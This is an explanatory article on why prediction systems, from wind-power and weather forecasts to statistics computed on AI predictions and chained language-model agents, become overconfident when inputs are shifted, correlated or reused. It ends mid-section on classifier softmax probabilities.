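# Why AI predictions become overconfident when their inputs are shifted, correlated or reused, with lessons from weather forecasting

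## Confidence, calibration and ensemble forecasts

Many prediction systems attach a level of confidence to their predictions, either as a probability that an event will happen or as a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. A system is overconfident when its probabilities are too extreme, or its ranges too narrow, for how often it is right. Weather forecasting is a good place to study the problem because forecasters make predictions every day and can soon check their stated confidence against the actual weather.

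In wind power, for example, a weather model forecasts tomorrow's wind, and a second model uses that forecast to predict a wind farm's output, with a range that should contain the actual output 90% of the time. The weather model is called the upstream model, and the power model, which takes the weather model's output as its input, is called the downstream model. Somers (2026), in *The Cost of Coverage*, tested six ways of producing such ranges at two British wind farms, using wind forecasts from the US weather agency NOAA. For forecasts a day ahead, the ranges from four methods contained the actual output about 90% of the time or slightly more. The ranges from the other two contained it only 78% to 84% of the time, so they missed roughly twice as often as they should have. Such misses can be expensive because British generators settle their accounts every half-hour and pay for deviations from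 what they contracted to deliver. On 8 January 2025, a shortfall in forecast wind helped push the balancing price to £2,900 per megawatt-hour.

Somers also examined the periods when the wind blew at 11 metres per second or more. In 16% of them the weather model had forecast only average wind, and in those cases the ranges contained the actual output about 55% of the time, averaged over the six methods. This figure covers only periods when the weather forecast was already wrong, and even perfectly calibrated 90% ranges would have their misses concentrated in such periods. The 78–84% figure is the better measure of overconfidence because it covers every forecast. The 55% figure does show how an error in the weather forecast carries through to the power forecast, because the power model had little information to indicate that its input was wrong.

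Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges, so 90% ranges should have 90% coverage. Calibration is broader and means that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the main global forecasting systems, calls such forecasts "reliable". ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on ensemble forecasting gives the example of a 70% chance that the temperature will pass some threshold. If the forecast is reliable, the temperature passes the threshold in 70% of the cases given that probability. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) count a model as calibrated only if its ranges have the right coverage at every level at once, at 50% as well as 90%.

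### Accuracy, calibration and scores

Accuracy and calibration are different. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and three forecasters each give a probability of rain every morning. A forecaster calls a day correctly if they gave a probability above 50% and it rained, or below 50% and it stayed dry.

| Forecaster | Stated probability of rain | Share of those days with rain | Days called correctly | Brier score |
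|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30% on all 100 days | 30% | 70 | 0.21 |
| Graded | 60% on 40 days; 10% on 60 days | 60%; 10% | 78 | 0.15 |
| Certain | 100% on the same 40 days; 0% on the other 60 | 60%; 10% | 78 | 0.22 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives no more information about tomorrow than a climate table would. The graded and certain forecasters are equally accurate, since their forecasts are on the same side of 50% every day, but only the graded one is calibrated. The certain forecaster is overconfident: when it gives a 100% chance of rain, the day stays dry four times in ten.

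A useful forecast must be sharp as well as calibrated. Sharp forecasts have probabilities close to 0 or 1 and narrow ranges, and forecasters want as much sharpness as they can get while staying calibrated. Forecasts can also be calibrated over a whole set but not over every part of it. A commenter on a post by Jessica Hullman, on a Columbia University statistics blog, pointed out that someone who predicts the weather from whole-year frequencies can be calibrated over the year and badly off in December. At Kelmarsh, one of the two farms in the wind farm data, a standard time-series method had 92% coverage a day ahead, which looks fine, but its coverage was 99% when the forecast wind was low and 45% when it was high.

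Hullman's own post explains that a decision-maker who knows only the stated probability can do no better than to treat a calibrated probability as the true one. This guarantee doesn't hold for someone who knows more, as a doctor may about a patient.

The last column of the table gives the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For N forecasts it is

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

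where pᵢ is the stated probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast followed by rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09; the same forecast followed by a dry day scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. In the table the certain forecaster does worse than the constant one, despite calling eight more days correctly, because each confident miss costs a full point.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability that he or she actually believes. The algebra is short. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

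p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p(1 − p) term depends on the weather, so the forecaster cannot change it. The (q − p)² term is the penalty for stating a probability other than p, and it is zero only when q = p. With a true probability of 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest forecast and 0.25 for a forecast of 90%. Some scores that look sensible instead reward overconfidence, both in people and in models during training. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, a forecaster who believed in a 70% chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

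For quantities such as temperature or wind speed, forecasters mostly use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far the whole forecast distribution lies from the value that occurred. One can think of it as the sum of the Brier scores for every possible threshold (the chance that the wind stays below 5 metres per second, below 6, and so on). A distribution scores badly if its centre is in the wrong place, or if its centre is right but it is too wide. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, as Bruninx, van Binsbergen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles*.

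The CRPS is proper too, and developers of AI weather models have begun to train on it directly. A model with a good CRPS can still be miscalibrated, because the score rewards both sharpness and calibration, and a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. The same is true of the Brier score. If the certain forecaster had said 90% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%, the score would have been 0.19, better than the constant forecaster's 0.21, but the forecasts would still have been overconfident. Asch and colleagues found overconfidence in three leading models that use AI (GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS). In most cases, the forecast ranges contained the outcome less often than they should have, and the problem was worst in extreme weather.

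### How a weather forecast is made

A modern forecast takes five steps.

1. Satellites, weather stations, aircraft, ships and balloons observe the atmosphere. ECMWF takes in around 800 million observations a day, according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026).
2. These observations leave gaps, so the centre combines them with a short-range forecast that started from the previous estimate. The result is the analysis, the best available estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes this procedure, which meteorologists call data assimilation, and also an experimental AI system that skips it and predicts straight from observations.
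3. A forecast model starts from the analysis and computes the weather some hours later, then takes its own result as the next starting point, and so on. A physics-based model does this by solving equations for the motion of the air. An AI model has learned from past weather how one state tends to follow another.
4. The centre repeats the run many times. Nobody knows the starting state exactly, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors at the start grow. ECMWF makes one control run and 50 more with slight changes to the starting state and to the model itself. Such a set of forecasts for the same event is an ensemble, and each run is a member. If 36 of the 51 members bring rain to a town, the raw probability of rain there is about 70%. The spread, which is the standard deviation of the members around their mean, indicates how uncertain the forecast is.
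5. Post-processing corrects the output statistically. Raw ensembles tend to be biased and too narrow, since the changes between members do not represent every error in the starting state and the model. A common method shifts the ensemble's mean and rescales its spread to fit recent outcomes. Phipps, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Post-Processing for Wind Power Forecasts*, applied it to ensembles of power forecasts and refitted it every day to the previous 40 days.

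ECMWF issued its first operational forecasts in 1979, without estimates of uncertainty, and its first ensemble forecasts in 1992. The current ensemble has a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres and extends up to 15 days ahead (ECMWF, *Medium Range Ensemble*). Since 2025, ECMWF has also run an AI model daily alongside its physics-based model.

An AI model of this kind needs decades of past weather to learn from. Raw observations have gaps, and because forecasting centres have kept improving their models, a jump in an archive of old analyses may reflect a software upgrade rather than a change in the weather. A reanalysis avoids both problems. It reconstructs past weather by using the same modern model and assimilation system to process the observations of the whole period (ECMWF, 2020). The best known is ERA5, which reaches back to 1940 at a resolution of about 30 kilometres. ECMWF's *Powering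 the AI weather revolution* says that most of the leading AI weather models learned from ERA5 because it covers the whole globe and its variables are physically consistent with one another. A successor, ERA6, is in production, and ECMWF expects to publish the first part towards the end of 2027.

A reanalysis such as ERA5 is still an estimate. Where instruments were sparse, its values come largely from the model that filled the gaps. An AI model trained on ERA5 can also learn the errors in the data, and a test that treats ERA5 as the truth will not reveal them.

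### What stated confidence assumes about the inputs

A 90% range means that ranges of this width would have contained nine in ten outcomes in the existing data. Applying it to a new forecast assumes that the new data have the same distribution as the old, that the data points are independent, and that the data used to set the range had not already been used to build the model. Shifted inputs can break the first assumption, correlated inputs the second, and reused inputs the third.

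A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is given in use. The new inputs may come from a different source or fall in a different range of values. Phipps and colleagues changed the source when they fitted power models to ERA5 weather, to capture the real relation between wind and power, and then fed them ensemble forecasts. At a German onshore site, the resulting power ensembles were too narrow. The weather ensembles were also slightly too narrow, but calibrating them first hardly improved the power ensembles. A change of range occurs when, for example, a storm brings stronger winds than any in the training record. The model will still produce a prediction and an uncertainty range, but its past performance doesn't show that either is reliable under those conditions.

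Inputs may also be correlated. Five wind forecasts that agree are strong evidence if their errors are independent. If each has a typical error of 2 metres per second, their average has a typical error of 2/√5, or about 0.9. But if all five started from the same faulty analysis and share its error completely, the average is no better than any one of them, and a system that assumes independence will state a range less than half as wide as it should be. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the number of independent data points that would carry the same information. Data from a single site are also correlated, because the wind at noon resembles the wind at half past eleven. Somers had around six thousand forecasts per method at each farm, which provide much less evidence than six thousand independent ones would.

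Finally, the data used to measure a model's errors may already have been used to train it. A model can fit its training data very closely, including the quirks, and its errors on that data are then a poor guide to its errors on new data. Bruninx and colleagues forecast the output of all nine Belgian offshore wind farms, training on data from 2021 to 2023 and testing on 2024. One of their models, run with its default settings, had an average CRPS of 1.8% of installed capacity on the training data and 6.0% on the test year. Tuning its settings narrowed the gap to 4.4% against 5.6%. Setting the width of the untuned model's ranges by its training errors would have made them perhaps a third as wide as they needed to be.

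Reuse can be harder to spot in forecasting than this example suggests, because a careless test may use information that nobody had at the time of the forecast. To prevent this, Somers dropped training data whose outcomes would not yet have been known, assumed a six-hour delay before each weather forecast became available, and used each error only after its outcome was known. Those steps make the 78–84% coverage a fair measurement. However, a model can still fit its training data too closely and produce ranges that are too narrow as a result. Somers does not work out how much of the shortfall came from that and how much from errors in the wind forecasts.

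## Predictions used as if they were observations

A downstream model is often trained on measured inputs but then run on predicted ones. For example, an engineer can use a wind farm's records to fit a good relation between the wind measured at the turbines and the power they produced. To predict tomorrow's power, the engineer has to use the forecast wind instead. The relation's stated uncertainty covers how much the power varies at a given wind speed, but not the uncertainty in the forecast wind speed.

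### The missing part of the error

Let x be the true input, x̂ the predicted input and y the outcome. Assume that anyone who knew the true input would learn nothing more about the outcome from the forecast, since turbines respond to the wind, whatever the forecast was. The law of total variance then gives the uncertainty about y for someone who has only the forecast:

Var(y | x̂) = E[Var(y | x) | x̂] + Var(E[y | x] | x̂)

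The term E[Var(y | x) | x̂] is the noise, the scatter in the outcome that would remain even if the input were measured perfectly. The term Var(E[y | x] | x̂) is the input error carried through to the outcome. One forecast is consistent with many true winds, each with a different expected power. Training on measured inputs exposes a model only to the noise, so its ranges allow only for the noise. If the noise is the same at every input, those ranges will be too narrow whenever the forecast is imperfect and the expected outcome depends on the input.

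The amount of variance left out depends on how steeply the outcome changes with the input. For small errors, it is roughly the squared slope of the relation times the variance of the true input given the forecast. A turbine's power climbs steeply at moderate wind speeds and levels off once the turbine reaches its maximum output. An error of 1 metre per second therefore affects predicted power much more in moderate winds than in stronger ones, so the same power model can be badly overconfident in moderate winds and about right in stronger ones.

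The centre of the range can also be wrong. The relation gives the expected outcome when the true input is exactly x̂. An unusually high forecast is typically high partly because of error, and the true input tends to be less extreme, so the best prediction of the outcome is closer to the long-run average than the relation implies.

### Perfect prog and model output statistics

Meteorologists met this problem early. The first numerical models could forecast the broad pattern of pressure but not the temperature in a particular town. In 1959 the American meteorologist William Klein and his colleagues used regression to relate observed local weather to observed pressure patterns, then put forecast patterns into the equation in place of the observed ones. The method is known as perfect prog, short for "perfect prognosis". According to the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Perfect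 prognostic*, the name comes from treating the weather model's output as perfect.

Glahn and Lowry introduced the main alternative, model output statistics (MOS), in 1972. MOS regresses observed local weather on archived model forecasts for the same time. It differs from perfect prog only in its input data, but this difference lets the regression account for errors in the forecasts. If the forecasts run two degrees too warm, the equation subtracts two degrees. If they carry little information ten days ahead, the ten-day equation gives them little weight.

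MOS predictions therefore shrink toward the long-run average as the lead time grows. *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts* (Kalnay, 2003) gives the error variances once a forecast has lost all skill. The error variance of MOS equals the variance of the climate, the same as for a forecaster who always predicts the seasonal average. The error variance of the raw forecast approaches twice that, plus the square of any bias, because the forecast and the weather have become unrelated draws from the same climate. For this reason, Kalnay notes, forecasters have made little use of perfect prog except at very short lead times.

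### A worked example

Suppose the true input and the outcome each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and all variables are normally distributed. The outcome is 0.8 times the true input plus noise with a variance of 0.36. The forecast input also has a variance of 1, and its correlation with the true input is 0.5.

Perfect prog estimates the slope of 0.8 from observations, along with a typical error of √0.36 = 0.6. Its 90% range is therefore the prediction plus or minus 1.645 × 0.6, or 0.99. But when the predicted x̂ replaces the observed x, the error becomes 0.8(x − x̂) plus the noise. The difference x − x̂ has variance 1 + 1 − 2(0.5) = 1, so the error has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The typical error is then 1.0 instead of 0.6, and the 90% range contains the outcome only about 68% of the time.

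MOS regresses the outcome on the forecast, which gives a slope of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The error variance is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, so the typical error is about 0.92. Because MOS measures this error on real forecasts, its reported error matches its actual error, and its wider range of ±1.51 contains the outcome 90% of the time, as intended.

Perfect prog's error variance of 1 has three sources. Noise contributes 0.36. Input error contributes 0.48, which is the square of the slope (0.64) times the share of the input's variance that the forecast leaves unexplained (0.75). The last 0.16 comes from using a slope of 0.8 instead of the correct 0.4. MOS removes the 0.16 and includes the rest in its stated error variance. Nobody who has only this forecast can remove the 0.48, but perfect prog's stated error variance leaves it out.

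The table repeats the calculation for better and worse forecasts. Reading down it is like moving to longer lead times.

| Correlation of forecast with true input | Perfect prog: stated error | Perfect prog: actual error | Coverage of its 90% range | MOS slope | MOS: stated and actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 84% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
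| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 75% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 68% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.0 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 56% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Even with a good forecast, one with a correlation of 0.9, coverage falls to 84%. The two methods are then almost equally accurate, with typical errors of 0.70 and 0.69, so comparing their accuracy alone would not reveal that perfect prog is overconfident. At a correlation of 0.5, perfect prog's typical error rises to 1.0, no better than predicting the average every day, but its stated error is unchanged.

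Widening perfect prog's ranges until they contain 90% of past outcomes corrects the coverage only on average. In the example, the ranges widen from ±0.99 to ±1.645. Coverage is then 93% when the forecast input is 0 but 82% when it is 2, because the centre of the range is still wrong for extreme forecasts.

Another remedy is to keep the relation learned from observations and apply it to each member of an ensemble of forecasts. The scatter among the results estimates the input error. This works only if the ensemble is calibrated and the forecaster then adds the noise, which the scatter among weather forecasts does not include. Leaving out the noise may explain why the power ensembles of Phipps and colleagues stayed too narrow even with calibrated weather ensembles.

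### What MOS costs

Marzban, Kalnay and Sandgathe, in *More on MOS, Perfect Prog, and More*, worked out the comparison for linear equations in general. If all the quantities have variance 1, if ρ_P is the correlation of the outcome with the observed input, and if ρ_M is its correlation with the forecast input, then the error variances are

V_P = 1 + ρ_P² − 2ρ_P ρ_M (perfect prog)

V_M = 1 − ρ_M² (MOS)

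V_P − V_M = (ρ_P − ρ_M)²

With ρ_P = 0.8 and ρ_M = 0.4, these give the 1.0, 0.84 and 0.16 of the example. The difference is a square, so perfect prog's error variance is never smaller than that of MOS when both methods take their input from the same hour. Perfect prog also has a bias equal to its slope times the gap between the average observed input and the average forecast input, while MOS has no bias because its regression corrects for that gap.

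These results assume that the forecaster knows the coefficients exactly. In practice the forecaster estimates them from N past cases, and in the formulas of Marzban and colleagues the variance this adds to a prediction is proportional to

(1/N) × (1 + z²)

where z is the number of standard deviations between today's input and the average input in the training data. For an input three standard deviations out, the added variance is ten times what it is for an average one. Perfect prog can draw on decades of observations, so its N is large. MOS can use only the forecasts that a particular weather model has made, and so its coefficients are least certain in unusual weather, where the archive has few cases.

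According to Kalnay, MOS works best with several years of training forecasts from a weather model that stays unchanged during those years and afterwards. These conditions conflict with forecasting centres' wish to keep improving their models. After an upgrade, the old equations correct errors that the new model may no longer make. Kalnay reports that the US National Weather Service derived new equations only every five or ten years, and that it pooled stations within a few similar regions to get enough data.

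Updating the coefficients after every new observation partly solves this problem. Kalnay reports a test on 24-hour temperature forecasts at eight US stations in July and August 1997. The raw forecasts had a typical error of 5.36 degrees. A regression with one input, updated step by step, stabilized within a few days and reduced the error to 3.07. Full MOS, with more than ten inputs and several years of training, reduced it to 2.29. The updated regression adapts quickly to a new model but is less accurate than full MOS. These figures measure accuracy, not calibration.

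Marzban and colleagues also examined a compromise that uses a reanalysis. One regression predicts the reanalysis from the forecast, and a second predicts the local weather from the reanalysis. Only the first needs the short archive, and the second can use fifty years of data. Like MOS, the method is unbiased. Its error variance is never lower than that of MOS, but its coefficients are less uncertain when the reanalysis record is longer. In the worked example, with a perfect reanalysis, the slopes would be 0.5 and 0.8, and their product, 0.4, equals the MOS slope. A forecaster who reported only the scatter around the equation for local weather would again state an error of 0.6, and would be as overconfident as with perfect prog.

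MOS is also less sharp, which matters most for rare events. In the example, its central prediction goes above 1 only when the forecast input is above 2.5, on about 0.6% of days, although the outcome itself goes above 1 on 16% of days. Users who read only the central prediction will think that MOS misses nearly every extreme, so the probabilities are more useful. Suppose the forecast input is 2 and users want to know the chance of an outcome above 2, which happens on 2.3% of all days. Perfect prog gives it a 25% chance and MOS gives it about 10%, which is how often it happens on such days. Perfect prog's figure is overconfident, even though it looks like a better warning. Making the warning sharper while keeping it calibrated would require a better forecast.

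An AI weather model trained on ERA5 but started from a different analysis has a milder form of the same mismatch between training and use.

### Statistics computed on AI predictions

Researchers now use AI predictions in place of measurements that are slow or expensive to make. A biologist may use predicted protein structures, a geographer may use a model's estimates from satellite images, and a developer may have one language model grade the answers of another. They usually want to estimate something about a whole population, such as an average or the strength of an association, and give an uncertainty range for it. If they treat the predictions as observations, the range accounts for the limited number of cases but not for the errors in the predictions.

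*Revisiting inference after prediction* (Motwani and Witten, 2024) describes what goes wrong when a researcher estimates the slope of an outcome Y on a covariate X using predictions f in place of real outcomes. The true slope is Cov(X, Y)/Var(X), but the estimate converges on Cov(X, f)/Var(X), which does not include Y. More data narrows the 95% range around the wrong value, so the range becomes less likely to contain the true slope. In their simulations, Motwani and Witten trained prediction models on 300 cases, held them fixed and applied them to 1,000 simulated datasets at each sample size. The 95% ranges from uncorrected predictions contained the true slope well below 95% of the time, and larger samples made this worse. The ranges were right only when the prediction model exactly matched the true average of Y for every input, which no real model does. A correction that Wang, McCormick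 and Leek proposed in 2020 failed in the same way because it also converged on the wrong quantity.

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proposed a correction that converges on the right answer. It needs a small sample with both predictions and true outcomes. In an invented example of estimating an average, a model has classified 20,000 plots of forest from satellite images, and inspectors have visited another 500.

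1. Average the predictions over the large set. The model classifies 40% of the 20,000 plots as cleared.
2. Apply the same model to the inspected plots and compare. It classifies 205 of the 500 as cleared (41%), but the inspectors found only 175 (35%). The model therefore overestimates clearing by 6 percentage points. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this average error the rectifier.
3. Subtract the rectifier from the large-sample estimate, which gives 40% − 6% = 34%.
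4. Set the width of the range from the uncertainty in both the rectifier and the average prediction.

In symbols, with N unlabelled cases and n labelled ones, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

where the X̃ᵢ are the unlabelled cases, and the 95% range is

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²_(f−Y)/n + σ²_f/N)

Here σ²_(f−Y) is the variance of the model's errors and σ²_f is the variance of its predictions. Since N is large, the width depends mostly on the errors. If the model and the inspectors disagreed on 50 of the 500 plots, the three possible analyses would give the following results.

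| Method | Estimate of cleared land | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions treated as data | 40% | 39.3% to 40.7% |
| Inspected plots only | 35% | 30.8% to 39.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 34% | 31.2% to 36.8% |

The analysis that treats predictions as data has by far the narrowest range, which doesn't overlap with either of the others. Prediction-powered inference does about as well as 1,100 inspections would without a model.

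Angelopoulos and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference on six real problems where the answer was available. In all six, the range calculated by treating predictions as observations missed the true value. One problem was whether cells chemically modify proteins more often in regions with no fixed structure. An earlier study had identified such regions with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structure, and had used the predictions as data. That approach considerably overestimated the association. To establish that an association existed, prediction-powered inference needed 316 labelled observations, while an analysis using labels alone needed 799. To establish that the Amazon had lost forest between 2000 and 2015, it needed 21 labelled plots instead of 35. Across the six problems, it reduced the number of labels needed by about 15% to 60%.

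*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for this correction. The labelled cases must be a random sample of the population, so that the model's errors on them are typical, and the inputs must be complete. The model must also have been trained on other data, because its errors on cases it was trained on would be misleadingly small. Kalnay's requirement that the weather model stay unchanged serves the same purpose as the random sample, because past errors can correct new predictions only if the new errors are of the same kind.

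Song and colleagues tested what happens when labelling depends on the outcome, using a dataset of 46,418 observations with both true and predicted house prices. They made expensive homes two, five or ten times as likely to have a label. Every method they tried gave biased results, including the ordinary analysis of the labelled homes alone, and stronger selection generally made the bias worse. No statistical test can rule this problem out, because the outcomes needed to detect it are missing. Researchers have to prevent it by choosing at random which cases to label.

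Prediction-powered inference can also fail to help. When labels are scarce relative to predictions, Song and colleagues show, it beats the labels-only analysis only if

Var(f) < 2 Cov(Y, f)

The perfect prog forecasts of the worked example fall on this boundary. Their variance is 0.64, twice their covariance with the outcome of 0.32, so they would contribute nothing. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the predictions by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen to make the range as narrow as possible. For those forecasts the best factor is 0.5, which reduces the slope from 0.8 to 0.4, the MOS slope. PPI++ and MOS both use pairs of predictions and outcomes to estimate how much weight to give the predictions. If the predictions are worthless, both methods give the same result as they would without them.

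On the house-price data, PPI++ used predictions from a model trained on 23,000 separate homes. The 90% range for the effect of income was about 9% narrower than with labels alone, a modest gain, and coverage stayed close to 90%. The guarantee applies to averages and associations over a population, and doesn't make the prediction for any single home or plot more trustworthy.

### Agents that pass on an answer without its doubt

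A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in steps, for instance by searching the web or running code. Developers often chain agents together, so that each one works on the previous one's text. Like the wind-power model, the receiving agent gets an input that may be a guess but has the same form as a fact.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, give an example of how uncertainty is lost between components. An agent has to choose one of three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%; in another, 36%, 34% and 30%. It sends the same top query both times, so nothing the next component computes from that query can distinguish the near-certain choice from the near-tie. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering because it makes a fragile decision look sound. For example, a complete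 command looks ready to run, and a fluent answer looks well reasoned.

In their experiment, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters answered questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one source. The model had to write a search query, read the results and answer. Shi and colleagues ran it 20 times on each question and grouped answers that meant the same thing. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the uncertainty is the entropy

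H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero when all 20 answers agree and grows as they scatter. They then tested how well a downstream predictor could tell the uncertain questions from the settled ones, given four kinds of message. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen uncertain case above a randomly chosen settled one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

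| What the upstream model passes on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The answer alone gave little indication of how uncertain it was, and adding a score helped surprisingly little. The accuracy column can mislead. Shi and colleagues applied a strict cut-off to 600 of the questions, and about 79% of those counted as uncertain. If the predictor's test had a similar mix, calling every question uncertain would have matched or beaten the accuracy of the first three messages. The AUROC doesn't have this weakness. The experiment measures whether doubt can be recovered after the handover, but it doesn't show that the final answers of a whole system become better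 calibrated.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) followed errors further down a chain of four agents: a researcher that took figures from company filings, an analyst that calculated changes and ratios, a writer that turned these into a report, and a reviewer that checked the report for consistency. Only the researcher saw the filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the researcher's output, across 140 questions, and looked for them after each stage. In one illustration, a false figure puts a company's costs at $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from this, the writer attributes the increase to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the reasoning.

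A language model searched for suspicious figures without access to the filings. It flagged 72.0% of the errors right after the researcher's stage, 60.4% after the analyst's, 53.2% after the writer's and 50.9% at the end. The share found by an automatic comparison with the correct figures fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. Neither method found 23.7% of the errors in the final report, although every error had been detectable at the start. The biggest drop in detection came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculated ones, because a reader then has to undo the calculation to find the error.

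Singh and Pawar also compared where to place checks. Of the errors, 60.7% survived into the final report with no checks, 58.4% with one check at the end, and 16.2% with a check after every handover. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than its method, but the comparison overstates this. The checks between agents passed corrections on to the next agent, while the check at the end could detect errors but not fix them, so it could hardly have lowered the number that survived. The result does show that early correction works, but the quality rating of the reports fell from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5, mostly because later agents sometimes dropped a false figure without replacing it with the right one.

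The three checks also overlapped heavily. Separately, they caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. Together they caught 76.9%, barely more than the check after the researcher caught alone. If their failures had been independent, they would have caught about 89% together, so a developer who multiplied the separate failure rates would have been overconfident about the pipeline's safety.

These experiments used planted errors and models that are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the rates will not carry over to current systems. But the loss of information does not depend on the model's strength, because even an excellent analyst can't tell a well-founded figure from a guess if both arrive in the same form without their sources.

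### Whether a confidence score is enough

The obvious repair is to send a confidence score with every answer and have the receiver include it in its own. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, give a formula for this. Let u be the chance that an agent makes an error of its own, rₚ the chance that the input from an upstream agent p is wrong, and αₚ the chance that the agent accepts that input if it is wrong. The chance that the agent's output is wrong is then

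r = 1 − (1 − u) Π(1 − αₚ rₚ)

where the product runs over all the upstream agents. Take a chain of four agents, each with a 10% chance of an error of its own and an 80% chance of accepting a wrong input. The risk is 10% after the first agent, 17% after the second, 22% after the third and 26% after the fourth. If the last agent reported only its own doubt, it would state 90% confidence in an answer that is right 74% of the time. This is the perfect prog error again, with the inherited risk in place of the input error.

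Liu and colleagues tested the formula on systems of four agents that solved maths problems, medical exam questions and programming tasks. It raised the AUROC by an average of 6.1% over each agent's local score. Some gains were large (from 0.600 to 0.791 for one model on the medical questions), but in a few cases the AUROC fell. AUROC measures only how often a wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a right one. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so the test does not establish that answers with a stated risk of 26% are wrong 26% of the time.

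The formula also treats errors from different upstream agents as independent. If a receiver relies on two agents that each have a 20% risk of error, the formula gives a 36% risk that at least one is wrong. If both agents copied the same source and so are always wrong together, the true risk is 20%. Here the assumption of independence overstates the risk, but it understates the risk when a receiver takes agreement between the two as confirmation.

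The scores that language models give their own answers often contain little information, which limits how much they can help. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the AUROC of these self-reported scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 across 27 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents. Several were at or below 0.5, the level expected from chance. The acceptance probabilities in the formula are also self-reported.

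Even a perfectly calibrated score is enough for deciding whether to act on an answer or check it first only if nothing further will be learned, and it is not enough for revising the answer. Suppose an agent passes on answer A with 60% confidence. The other 40% might belong entirely to one rival, B, or be spread evenly over B and nineteen others. The next agent then finds evidence that rules out B and has no bearing on the other answers. A becomes certain in the first case, but its probability rises only to 61% in the second. An agent that received only the score can't determine which revision is correct. Weather forecasters avoid this problem when they pass on a whole ensemble instead of one forecast with an error bar.

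*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried the equivalent for language models. The upstream model passes on a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and some data from the model's internal state. As new evidence arrives, a small trained component adjusts the weights, and the answer with the largest weight becomes the final answer. In the tests, the receiver got the list and new evidence, but never saw the upstream model's evidence. The method gave better answers and a higher AUROC than four other ways of tracking uncertainty in all eight combinations of four question sets and two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On yes-or-no questions with one of the models, its answers scored 0.83 against 0.79 for the best alternative, and its AUROC was 0.80 against 0.70.

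Some of that advantage may come from training the component on questions with known answers. But in comparisons designed to separate the two effects, the internal data still helped beyond what the weights and the size of the component could explain. Passing on internal data requires access to the inside of the upstream model and a receiver built to use the data, which rules it out for many systems that combine models from different companies. Those systems can still pass on, in ordinary text, the leading alternatives, their probabilities and the source of each claim. In the confidence-laundering experiment, a description in words recovered considerably more of the doubt than a score did.

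## Inputs unlike the training data

A model can be overconfident even when its input contains no errors, if the input is unlike anything in the training data. The model calculates its confidence from the input, and that confidence may not fall for an unusual input unless part of the calculation measures how closely the input resembles the training data.

### How scores become probabilities

A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, first computes a raw score for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

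pₖ = e^(fₖ) / Σ e^(fᵣ)

where fₖ is the score for class k and the sum runs over all the classes. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f₁ − f₂)))

Suppose a packing plant trains a classifier to tell grapefruit from lemons by diameter, using fruit between 5 and 12 centimetres across. In the trained classifier, the grapefruit score minus the lemon score is 1.5 × (diameter − 8), with diameter in centimetres.

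| Diameter | Score difference | Stated chance of grapefruit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 0 | 50% |
| 9 cm | 1.5 | 82% |
| 10 cm | 3 | 95% |
| 12 cm | 6 | 99.8% |
| 25 cm | 25.5 | over 99.9999% |

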